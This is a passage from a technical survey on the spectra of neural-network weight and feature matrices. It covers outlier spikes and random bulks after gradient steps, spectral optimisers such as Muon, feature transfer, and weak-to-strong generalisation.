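| 3 | N^(−0.2) | c₄ | no |

Moniri and Hassani used these exponents in a simulation with tanh units and found one outlier after the first step and two after the second. This second count equals Λ only by coincidence. One of the two outliers is the k = 0 spike, which Λ excludes, and the k = 1 spike, which Λ includes, is missing because tanh has no quadratic part.

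Swapping the two exponents, so that α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.3, raises Λ from 2 to 3, because a larger first step makes every power of δ larger. If α₁ + α₂ < 1/2, then Λ = 0 and the second step adds no new kind of spike. On a reused batch, the two steps are then equivalent to a single step of size η₁ + η₂. This always happens when α₁ = 0, consistent with the earlier result that constant-size steps add up and leave the fitted predictor linear.

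### Fresh and reused batches

Whether the extra spikes point towards the target depends on the data for the second step. On an example from the batch that produced β, the linear prediction is

⟨β, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/n₀ + (the contributions of the other examples).

Since ‖xᵢ‖² is close to d, the prediction contains the example's own label multiplied by d/n₀. In the proportional limit, this memorised part does not vanish. For a single-index target, the overlap of bₖ with the target direction converges to

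⟨bₖ, w⋆⟩ → E[zy((d/n₀)y + g₁z + G)ᵏ],

where z = ⟨w⋆, x⟩ and G is independent Gaussian noise of variance (d/n₀)E[y²]. On a fresh batch the term (d/n₀)y is absent.

If the target has no linear part, then g₁ = 0, and on fresh data the expression factorises into E[zy]·E[Gᵏ] = 0. Every bₖ then misses the target. On a reused batch the expression contains higher powers of the label, and these can have a linear part even when the label itself has none. For the target H₃, with y = z³ − 3z, the overlap is zero at k = 1, but at k = 2 it is

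(d/n₀)²E[zy³] = 324(d/n₀)².

Moniri and Hassani ran a simulation with this target, using d = 14,000, N = 20,000 and n₀ = 40,000. After two steps on the same batch, the second singular vector of the weights aligned with w⋆. When the second step used fresh data, neither the first nor the second singular vector aligned with it. In both cases, the largest outlier contained no information about the target, because the vector β is pure sampling noise for H₃.

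In the table, the k = 2 spike has the same order as the bulk, so constants determine whether it is visible. Here d/n₀ = 0.35, so the overlap of b₂ with w⋆ is about 40. With Gaussian readout weights and the Hermite coefficients of tanh, the spike's strength is then at least 10, above the BBP threshold of about 1.1.

Reusing a batch does not help if y is an even function of z, such as z² − 1. The expression for the overlap then changes sign when z does, so its average is zero for every k. Two steps at these step sizes therefore cannot find an even single-index target, whether or not they reuse the batch.

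Training on fresh batches can also find more than one direction. Moniri and Hassani allow targets that are sums of functions along perpendicular directions, which includes the staircase example x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂². Their formula for fresh data gives b₁ overlaps of 2 with the first coordinate and −2 with the second, so b₁ points along (1, −1), up to sampling noise. This is the direction that the first step missed. The spike appears if α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1/2 and c₂ ≠ 0. Tanh has c₂ = 0, so it cannot learn this direction from fresh data in two such steps, but an activation with a quadratic part can.

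### When the number of steps grows with the dimension

All the theorems so far keep the number of steps fixed as d goes to infinity. Each constant-size step leaves a remainder of operator norm about 1/√N. The total vanishes for any fixed number of steps, but after about √N steps the bound no longer guarantees that it is small. The theorems also treat an initial overlap of 1/√d with the target as zero in the limit, but an overlap that grows by a constant factor at every step reaches order one after about log d steps. With d = 10,000 and an overlap that doubles each time, that takes seven steps. A theorem that holds for any fixed number of steps may therefore fail to describe an experiment with only ten.

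Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, let the number of steps grow in proportion to d. They train both layers of a two-layer network together, with N proportional to d and one new sample per step. The output is an average over the hidden units, so each readout weight is of order one and each step changes the weights by a constant divided by N.

Each first-layer weight vector is the sum of a component along the target direction and a perpendicular complement. Each update adds the perpendicular part of the current input to the complement, multiplied by a coefficient specific to each unit. The inputs point in random directions, but the pattern of coefficients across units partly repeats from step to step because it depends on the target's value and on the slowly changing weights. The repeated pattern accumulates into a spike whose direction in input space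 is a sum of random inputs and carries no information about the target.

In simulations with ReLU units, a tanh target, d = N = 1,000 and 2,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue of the complement's Gram matrix (the matrix of inner products between units) was 63.3, while the initial bulk ended at 4. Halving the dimensions roughly halved this eigenvalue, so it grows roughly in proportion to the width. Its contribution per unit was about 5.5 per cent of the complement's average squared length, but 40 per cent of the average squared length of the component along the target.

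Such a spike can increase the test error, because all the units respond together to an irrelevant combination of inputs. Demir and Doğan express this as an extra nonnegative variance term in the error of a simplified predictor. They then trained a network with d = N = 300, fixing the complement's directions at their initial values but letting its lengths and the component along the target change. This network reached a lower test error than one trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. But fixing the directions also stopped the complement from growing in length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the spike. This training method also requires knowing the target direction in advance.

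Replacing the complement's updates with Gaussian noise of matching mean and covariance provably leaves the test error unchanged in the limit, uniformly over any number of steps proportional to d. The theorem requires smooth activations with bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The evidence for the shape of the bulk is weaker. The relevant lemma bounds the bulk's departure from isotropy in Frobenius norm divided by N, and any matrix of this size satisfies that bound. The evidence that the spectrum consists of a random bulk with a few outliers therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

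### A bulk that shrinks or grows during training

In the two-layer theory, small steps leave the bulk of the weights alone because the network's output stays close to zero. If the output is not small, the gradient also acts on the initial weights. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, study this in a linear model with several outputs. The true map is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ of strength one, and the trained weights start as a random N × d matrix with entries of variance s²/d. With unlimited isotropic data, a step of size ε gives

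W ← (1 − ε)W + ε·uvᵀ.

After t steps, the bulk has shrunk by the factor (1 − ε)ᵗ and the spike has strength 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. The BBP threshold for a random matrix plus a rank-one term then gives the time at which the outlier appears:

t = −ln(1 + κ^(1/4)s) / ln(1 − ε), with κ = N/d and 0 < ε < 1.

The outlier emerges partly because the noise around the signal disappears. For κ = 0.5 and s = 1, a single step produces an outlier only if the step size ε exceeds 0.457. With smaller steps, the outlier appears later, at step 6 for ε = 0.1 and step 61 for ε = 0.01.

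Park and colleagues' calculation covers one step when the number of samples is proportional to d. The shrinking factor 1 − ε becomes 1 − εx, where x is an eigenvalue of the sample covariance of the inputs. With one sample per dimension, x ranges from 0 to 4, so at ε = 0.9 some bulk directions grow by a factor of up to 2.6. An outlier then exists only for a limited range of step sizes. In simulations with N = 12,800, it appeared and then merged back into the bulk as ε increased, and the range was wider with more samples. After 75 steps with tanh units, the boundaries they calculated for the first step still separated the regimes well. With ReLU units, the outlier boundary behaved much as it does in the linear model, where it moves to smaller step sizes as training continues.

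*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows that an outlier can also appear and then disappear during training. It studies a linear model with noisy labels, trained by gradient flow, the limit of many very small steps. The weight matrix is d × d, the number of samples is proportional to d, and the true map is a rank-one matrix θvvᵀ. Half the singular values of the input matrix equal 1 and half equal 0.1. The speed of learning is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the model learns the weak input directions 100 times more slowly. When it does fit them, least squares divides by their small singular value, which makes the fitted label noise ten times larger. The signal therefore produces an outlier early, when the model has learned mostly the strong directions, and the outlier disappears later as the amplified noise from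 the weak directions grows.

With as many samples as dimensions, the threshold θ for producing an outlier falls to its minimum of 1.69 at an intermediate time in training. It then rises to about 6.5 by convergence, according to the equations of Coeurdoux and colleagues. Signals with θ between these values produce an outlier only temporarily. If all the singular values equal 1, the threshold falls steadily to 0.71, and outliers persist once they appear. With only one sample per 100 dimensions, even the lowest threshold during training is about 41.

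The classification of signals into those that never appear, appear for good or appear temporarily is a conjecture, because the formula for the threshold is too complicated to analyse in general. Coeurdoux and colleagues prove only that the temporary case disappears when the inputs are nearly isotropic. They study A + Aᵀ instead of the weight matrix A to make the bulk tractable. In their numerical results, the top eigenvector's overlap with v peaked strictly inside the time window, which gives a natural stopping time, but they do not connect this peak to the test error.

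The effect does not require exactly two speeds. In simulations whose input covariance had a power-law spectrum, signals with θ = 2 and θ = 3 were visible only temporarily, while a signal with θ = 10 stayed visible. In a two-layer tanh network, outliers aligned with the signal left the bulk of both weight matrices at the same time and later returned to it. In a one-layer attention model, only the value matrix, which enters the output linearly, behaved this way. The key matrix had outliers perpendicular to the signal.

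The linear models of Park et al. and Coeurdoux et al. give opposite predictions for late training because their data differ. With unlimited noiseless data, the bulk disappears and the outlier remains, whereas with noisy labels and weak input directions, the bulk expands until it absorbs the outlier.

### Deeper networks, one layer at a time

For networks with more than two layers, exact spectra after joint training are out of reach so far. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, simplify the problem by training the layers in order from very small initial weights, with the later layers much smaller than the earlier ones. Interactions between units and between layers then drop out to leading order. If h(x) is the output of the previous layer, each unit's weight vector w changes per step by approximately

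η(p·E[yh] + q·E[yhhᵀ]w),

where the averages run over the training data and p and q are random numbers that depend on the unit's initial weights.

In the first layer, h is the input x, and the two averages are the sample versions of the first two in the expansion of a single gradient. However, many steps apply the matrix E[yxxᵀ] repeatedly, which amplifies its strongest eigenvectors exponentially. For the target z² − 1, this matrix averages to 2w⋆w⋆ᵀ, a spike along the target direction, so many small steps can find an even target that two steps miss. Since q may have either sign, eigenvalues of large absolute value matter regardless of sign.

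This suggests an algorithm without gradients, which Dandi and colleagues (2026) call Neural LoFi. At each layer, it computes the label-weighted matrix, projects the features onto its leading eigenvectors and applies a random nonlinear layer. The outputs are the features for the next layer, and a linear readout follows the last one. Depth helps because a function of high degree in the input may be of low degree in the features of an earlier layer. But this works only if each intermediate feature is detectable in the label-weighted averages at its own layer. As in the BBP transition, a feature becomes detectable when its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise. The effective dimension of the current features, rather than d, sets the level of that noise.

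Dandi and colleagues (2026) compared the algorithm with layer-by-layer gradient descent at classifying small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset as animals or vehicles. With little data and few gradient steps, the algorithm had lower test error for both fully connected and convolutional networks. This shows that the label-weighted averages contain useful features, but it does not show that ordinary training selects the same ones. The approximation behind the algorithm holds only early in training, and it is a hypothesis that the algorithm also models deep learning after that stage.

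## Spikes and bulks in trained networks, and what they are used to explain

Researchers have measured many spectra of networks trained to convergence but have few exact formulas for them. Some of these networks keep nearly the spectrum they had at initialisation, some gain a few outliers, and some develop a heavy tail with no clear edge. A bulk plus a few spikes describes only the first two cases well. Theorists have used this decomposition to explain when certain optimisers help, which features transfer to new tasks, and how a student network can outperform its teacher.

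### Weight matrices: a few outliers or a heavy tail

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, compared the squared singular values of trained weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law. They retrained LeNet5, a small network from 1998, to 99.25 per cent test accuracy on images of handwritten digits. For the first fully connected layer, whose weights form a 2,450 × 500 matrix, the law fitted the squared singular values up to about 3.5. A few lay just above this edge, and clear outliers ranged from about 5 to nearly 25.

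But for one 4,096 × 1,000 fully connected layer of AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, Martin and Mahoney found no good Marchenko–Pastur fit and no visible edge, so they fitted a power law instead. They sort weight spectra into "5+1" phases: random-like, bleeding-out, bulk plus spikes, bulk decay, heavy-tailed and, as the extra one, rank collapse. By reducing the batch size from 500 to 2, they moved a small version of AlexNet from random-like to heavy-tailed, and its test accuracy rose. The longer version of their paper, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), reports that the phases can also appear during training.

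A heavy-tailed spectrum differs from a bulk with many outliers because it has no upper edge, and therefore no BBP threshold to separate signal from noise. If the entries of a random matrix have a density that falls like x^(−1−μ) with μ < 4, the density of its squared singular values falls like t^(−1−μ/2). Martin and Mahoney use these heavy-tailed matrices to model strongly correlated weights, but stress that the individual trained weights need not be heavy-tailed.

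A fixed number of spikes cannot produce a heavy tail in the limiting eigenvalue histogram, because a low-rank term leaves that histogram unchanged. Spikes and a heavy tail are harder to tell apart at a single finite size. Fifty outliers among 1,000 eigenvalues look like a tail, and only measurements at several sizes would show whether their share stays at 5 per cent or shrinks.

### One network trained in four ways

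In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) obtained all three kinds of spectrum from one two-layer tanh network with d = 1,000, N = 1,500 and n = 2,000. The labels came from a softplus single-index target plus a small multiple of ‖x‖²/d, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Each run started from the same weights and trained both layers.

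| Optimiser | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | bulk unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | bulk unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | bulk and an outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | heavy tail |

Kernel regression with the initial neural tangent kernel had a test error of 0.319, so the networks with unchanged spectra did worse than a method that learns no features.

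The learning rates in the table are not in units of η. In this parameterisation, a gradient step with a constant learning rate changes the weights by only about 1/n of their initial size, but training takes on the order of n steps, so the changes can add up. For gradient descent on the first layer of a wide enough network, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that the total change over training has bounded Frobenius norm, in the scaling of W used here. This bound keeps the limiting histogram fixed but does not rule out outliers.

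The network was trained at different learning rates, each time until the training loss fell below 0.00001. Outliers in the weights and in the conjugate kernel appeared only above a threshold learning rate. Above that threshold, the top singular vector of the weights also aligned with the target direction, and the top eigenvector of the kernel aligned with the labels. This resembles the BBP transition, but the one-step formulas do not cover it because both layers were fully trained.

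Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight, gave the lowest test error and a heavy tail, but the tail alone does not explain the error. Weights drawn from a Cauchy distribution give a heavy-tailed kernel before training, and another network with heavy-tailed weights after training had a test error of 1.475, worse than predicting the mean label. In an experiment with five target directions, the top 100 eigenvectors of WᵀW aligned much better with those directions after Adam than after either form of gradient descent. Explaining the error therefore requires knowing which directions the tail contains.

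The ranking of optimisers was the same for a small convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Gradient descent left the histogram of the neural tangent kernel unchanged and reached 79 per cent accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent gave a heavier tail and 84 per cent accuracy, and Adam gave the heaviest tail and 86.4 per cent. No new outliers appeared, because this kernel already had outliers at initialisation.

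### Outliers in the hidden activations of language models

In language models, strong directions in the activations can come from sources unrelated to any label. The simplest source is the nonzero mean of units such as ReLU. This mean produces an outlier singular value whose left singular vector has nearly equal entries for all inputs, so it cannot separate the labels.

A few extreme activations can also produce an outlier eigenvalue. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured hidden activations in several language models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the largest absolute value was about 8,000, while in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B it reached only 30 to 40, in the final layers. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while the other models needed hundreds. Unlike an outlier caused by a nonzero mean, this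 kind can remain after the mean is subtracted. For example, if one unit takes the value 8,000 on one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere, its variance is about 64,000, far more than the combined variance of 1,500 other units with variance one.

Word frequencies can create a heavy tail in the spectrum. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) models token embeddings with a covariance whose kth eigenvalue is proportional to the frequency of the kth most common token. Token frequencies roughly follow a power law, so the eigenvalues do too. The paper assumes an exponent above 1, but in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) estimated an exponent of about 0.86 for their training text, in which the most common token made up about 1 token in 26.

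*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits power laws directly to hidden layers, taking the kth eigenvalue of a feed-forward layer's activation covariance to be proportional to k^(−α). It reports a sharp transition near α = 1.2. Below this value, it reports that at least half the directions are needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance, and above it fewer than 10 per cent. Summing the eigenvalues for 4,096 units gives a more gradual change, with the required share falling from about 50 per cent at α = 0.7 to 17 per cent at α = 1 and 3 per cent at α = 1.2. When eigenvalues follow a power law like this, any division into spikes and bulk depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

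Some methods use the Marchenko–Pastur law as a noise reference for language-model activations. *EigenTrack* (2025) uses it to detect hallucinations and unusual inputs, and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets outliers as task-relevant directions. An outlier is evidence against isotropic noise, but showing that it is relevant to a task requires a separate check against the labels.

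Wang and colleagues (2022) made this check while fine-tuning the pre-trained language model BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets. The conjugate kernel already had a heavy tail and several outliers before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, its largest eigenvalue fell and then rose, and its top eigenvector became more aligned with the labels even while the eigenvalue was falling.

### When spectral updates help

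An outlier can affect training even if it contains no label information. Muon, an optimiser now common in language-model training, adds momentum to each gradient matrix and then makes the singular values of the result approximately equal. Davis and Drusvyatskiy studied the same update without momentum, called spectral gradient descent, and derived a condition under which it should beat ordinary gradient descent.

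Let V be an m × N weight matrix that multiplies the features, so that the outputs are FVᵀ, and let the loss be ‖FVᵀ − Y‖F²/(2n) with gradient G. An update U changes the loss by

⟨G, U⟩ + ‖FUᵀ‖F²/(2n).

Gradient descent results from bounding ‖FUᵀ‖F by ‖F‖op‖U‖F, and the spectral update from bounding it by ‖F‖F‖U‖op. Minimising each bound guarantees that the loss falls by at least

- n‖G‖F²/(2‖F‖op²) for gradient descent;
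- n‖G‖*²/(2‖F‖F²) for the spectral update,

where ‖G‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The spectral guarantee is better if

‖G‖*²/‖G‖F² ≥ ‖F‖F²/‖F‖op².

The left side is the nuclear rank of the gradient and the right side is the stable rank of the features. Each is 1 for a rank-one matrix and equals the rank if all nonzero singular values are equal. To ensure a lower loss, not just a better guarantee, Davis and Drusvyatskiy require the left side to be at least twice the right.

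The spike in the features keeps the right side small. For Gaussian inputs, the mean square of a ReLU unit is π times the square of its mean. The trace of the feature covariance is therefore at most π times its largest eigenvalue, so the stable rank is at most about π, whatever the first-layer weights are. (The paper gives the factor in the mean as 1/(2π), but it should be 1/√(2π), which agrees with the bound of π.) A low stable rank in such a layer is therefore not evidence of learning. Untrained tanh features have zero mean, and for N = d their population covariance has a stable rank of about N/4.

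The bulk makes the left side large, but only after a few steps. Suppose Y = FV⋆ᵀ and training starts at V = 0. With C = FᵀF/n, the gradient after t steps of size ε is

−V⋆C(I − εC)ᵗ.

At first, the spike in C dominates and the gradient is close to rank one. With 1,000 ReLU units and a spike eigenvalue of 159, a step size of 1/318 halves the error along the spike at every step. After 20 steps, the error along the spike has fallen by a factor of about a million, while the error along a bulk direction with eigenvalue 1 is still 94 per cent of its initial value. The gradient is then spread over many bulk directions. For a spike that grows like d and a Gaussian V⋆ with m and N proportional to d, the gradient's nuclear rank stays of order d from about log d steps until order d steps.

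The condition never favours the spectral update for the readout of the two-layer networks studied above, because with a single output the readout's gradient has rank one.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy tested the spike's role most directly, by removing it. They first fitted a 100 × 100 matrix to 400 samples of random ReLU features, and spectral descent was much faster than gradient descent. They then replaced ReLU with SwiGLU, which multiplies two random projections of the input after passing one through a smooth activation. These features have a mean close to zero, so the spike caused by the mean disappears and the stable rank grows with the width. The condition favoring spectral descent failed during training, and gradient descent became the faster method.

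They also tracked both sides of the condition while training a small language model, NanoGPT, with Muon. The feed-forward activations had a stable rank far below the maximum of 3,072, and the corresponding gradients had a large nuclear rank. The condition holds by a smaller margin for the input embedding. Its input, a matrix of token indicators, has stable rank 26, and its gradient had a nuclear rank of about 100 early in training and 400 at the end. Using Muon-style updates for the embedding changed the loss only slightly, which is consistent with the smaller margin.

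Evidence from a larger model is less direct. Davis and Drusvyatskiy cite these validation losses for a 160-million-parameter language model after 10,000 steps:

| Weights trained with Muon | Ordinary feed-forward layers | Gated feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| None (Adam throughout) | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Feed-forward output matrices only | 3.702 | 3.784 |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

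Gated layers, such as SwiGLU, multiply two projections. Changing only the output matrices gives 62 per cent of the full gain with ordinary layers but 27 per cent with gated ones, as expected if gating weakens the mean-induced spike. But the full gain is slightly larger with gated layers, so the spike in these activations cannot explain all of Muon's advantage over Adam.

### Features for classes the network has not seen

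The spike that training creates is the useful one for transfer to a new task. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* studies a classifier after one gradient step of constant size. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the vector β is proportional to the difference between the class means of the training sample. If two new inputs have the same projection on β, only the initial random features can distinguish them.

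With more than two classes, the paper treats each pair as a separate problem with its own readout vector, and describes the gradient as having one rank-one term per pair. But the vectors β are all differences of the same class means, so the 45 pairs from ten classes give at most nine independent directions.

The paper measures how features from unseen classes cluster. Cohesion is the average inner product between the features of two examples from the same class. Separability is minus the average inner product between features from two different classes. For Gaussian classes with means μ and μ′ and a step of size one, keeping only linear terms gives an average inner product of about

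c₁²(N/d)⟨μ, μ′⟩ + c₁⁴⟨β, μ⟩⟨β, μ′⟩.

The first term comes from the bulk, which roughly preserves the geometry of the inputs, and the second comes from the spike. Cohesion therefore increases with the size of ⟨β, μ⟩. The spike separates two unseen classes if they lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the training classes, and moves them closer together if they lie on the same side.

The paper's analysis focuses on the spike, on the grounds that the random features become negligible in comparison. Its theorem does not imply this, because the spike and bulk parts can both be of order √n. For centred ReLU with N = d and β = μ = μ′ of length one, the bulk term is 0.25 and the spike term is 0.0625. The predicted effect of the training classes still holds, since only the spike term contains β.

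The gradient approximation also needs correcting. The network's initial output is of order one in this scaling, so β should be computed from the labels minus that output, as it is at the largest step size. The remainder then falls like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, not 1/n as the paper states.

Experiments with synthetic data support the predicted signs. After one step, cohesion rose with the unseen classes' similarity to β. Separability rose when the two unseen classes fell on opposite sides and dropped when they fell on the same side. Recall@1, the share of examples whose nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to the same class, rose and fell with separability.

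The paper then reports results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two deep image classifiers, trained on cars, birds, products and clothing and tested on unseen classes. Related training classes gave better clustering than unrelated ones in 29 of 32 comparisons. Adding all of ImageNet, a large general image collection, had no clear advantage over adding only its related classes. These results agree with the theory, but many other accounts of transfer would also predict that related data help.

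A more specific experiment removed test classes that the trained classifier assigned to the same training class as another test class. Recall@1 was on average 2.3 percentage points higher (range −6.0 to 12.7) than after removing the same number of classes at random, and the removal helped in 83 per cent of cases. This supports the prediction about sides, although none of the ResNet experiments separates the features into a spike and a bulk.

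### A student that outperforms its teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Researchers first demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proposes an explanation in which the student already has a useful spike from pre-training.

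Their nonlinear target is a sum of two functions,

y = g_e(⟨β_e, x⟩) + g_h(⟨β_h, x⟩),

along perpendicular directions. The easy function g_e has information exponent 1 and the hard function g_h has a higher one. The teacher is a random two-layer network that takes one gradient step of constant size on a number of samples proportional to d. By the result of Ba and colleagues, its weights gain a spike along β_e, up to sampling noise, but learn nothing about β_h.

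The student starts with weights

W̄ + τuβ_hᵀ,

where W̄ is random, u is a unit vector and τ is the strength of the spike from pre-training. It then takes one step on fresh inputs with labels from the teacher. The step adds a second spike that contains β_e and leaves the first in place, so the student's weights contain both directions. The random bulk has no preference for either.

In the theorem, ‖Wβ_h‖ tends to zero for the teacher and to a positive constant for the student. These limits make sense only for the learned part of the weights, because a random weight matrix already has ‖Wβ_h‖ close to √(N/d).

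The new spike is also a noisy copy of the teacher's. The teacher keeps its random readout a, and the linear part of its labels is proportional to

W₀ᵀa + ημ₁β.

The first vector is random and has length about one. The squared overlap of the student's new direction with β_e is 0.27 if the teacher's step size is 1 and 0.85 if it is 4, assuming tanh units, unlimited data in both stages and a first Hermite coefficient of 1 for g_e. The student therefore gains a direction it lacked, but the theorem does not bound its test error or show that it beats the teacher.

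The simulations in the main text test a linear version of the idea, in which the comparison of errors is exact. Teacher and student both use ridge regression, but the student applies it to features Γx, where Γ is the identity plus a strong spike along a direction learned in pre-training. Let ζ be the overlap of this direction with the true coefficient vector. The spike reduces the student's error by ζ²Δ_Γ, where Δ_Γ ≥ 0. The formula for Δ_Γ reflects that the student copies the teacher's coefficient along the spike without shrinking it, but shrinks everything it learned from the teacher in the bulk, including the teacher's errors.

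Without a spike, a student cannot outperform a teacher that already uses the best ridge penalty. Moniri and Hassani (2025) tested the case with a spike using d = 500, 2,000 samples for each model, noise of variance one and the best penalty for the teacher. In this setting their formula gives the following errors above the noise level, with the best penalty for the student:

| Model | Overlap ζ | Error above noise |
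|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 0.236 |
| Student | 0.68 | 0.225 |
| Student | 0.89 | 0.174 |
| Student | 0.98 | 0.089 |

The simulated student errors closely followed the theoretical curves. A moderately accurate spike helps very little, because the strong penalty that removes the teacher's errors also removes the part of the target outside the spike.

Longer training on the teacher's labels may undo the benefit. Moniri and Hassani warn that the student can forget β_h, but their one-step theorem does not cover this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a related effect in a different model, with a linear convolutional teacher and a ReLU convolutional student. When data were abundant, the student corrected some of the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse again.
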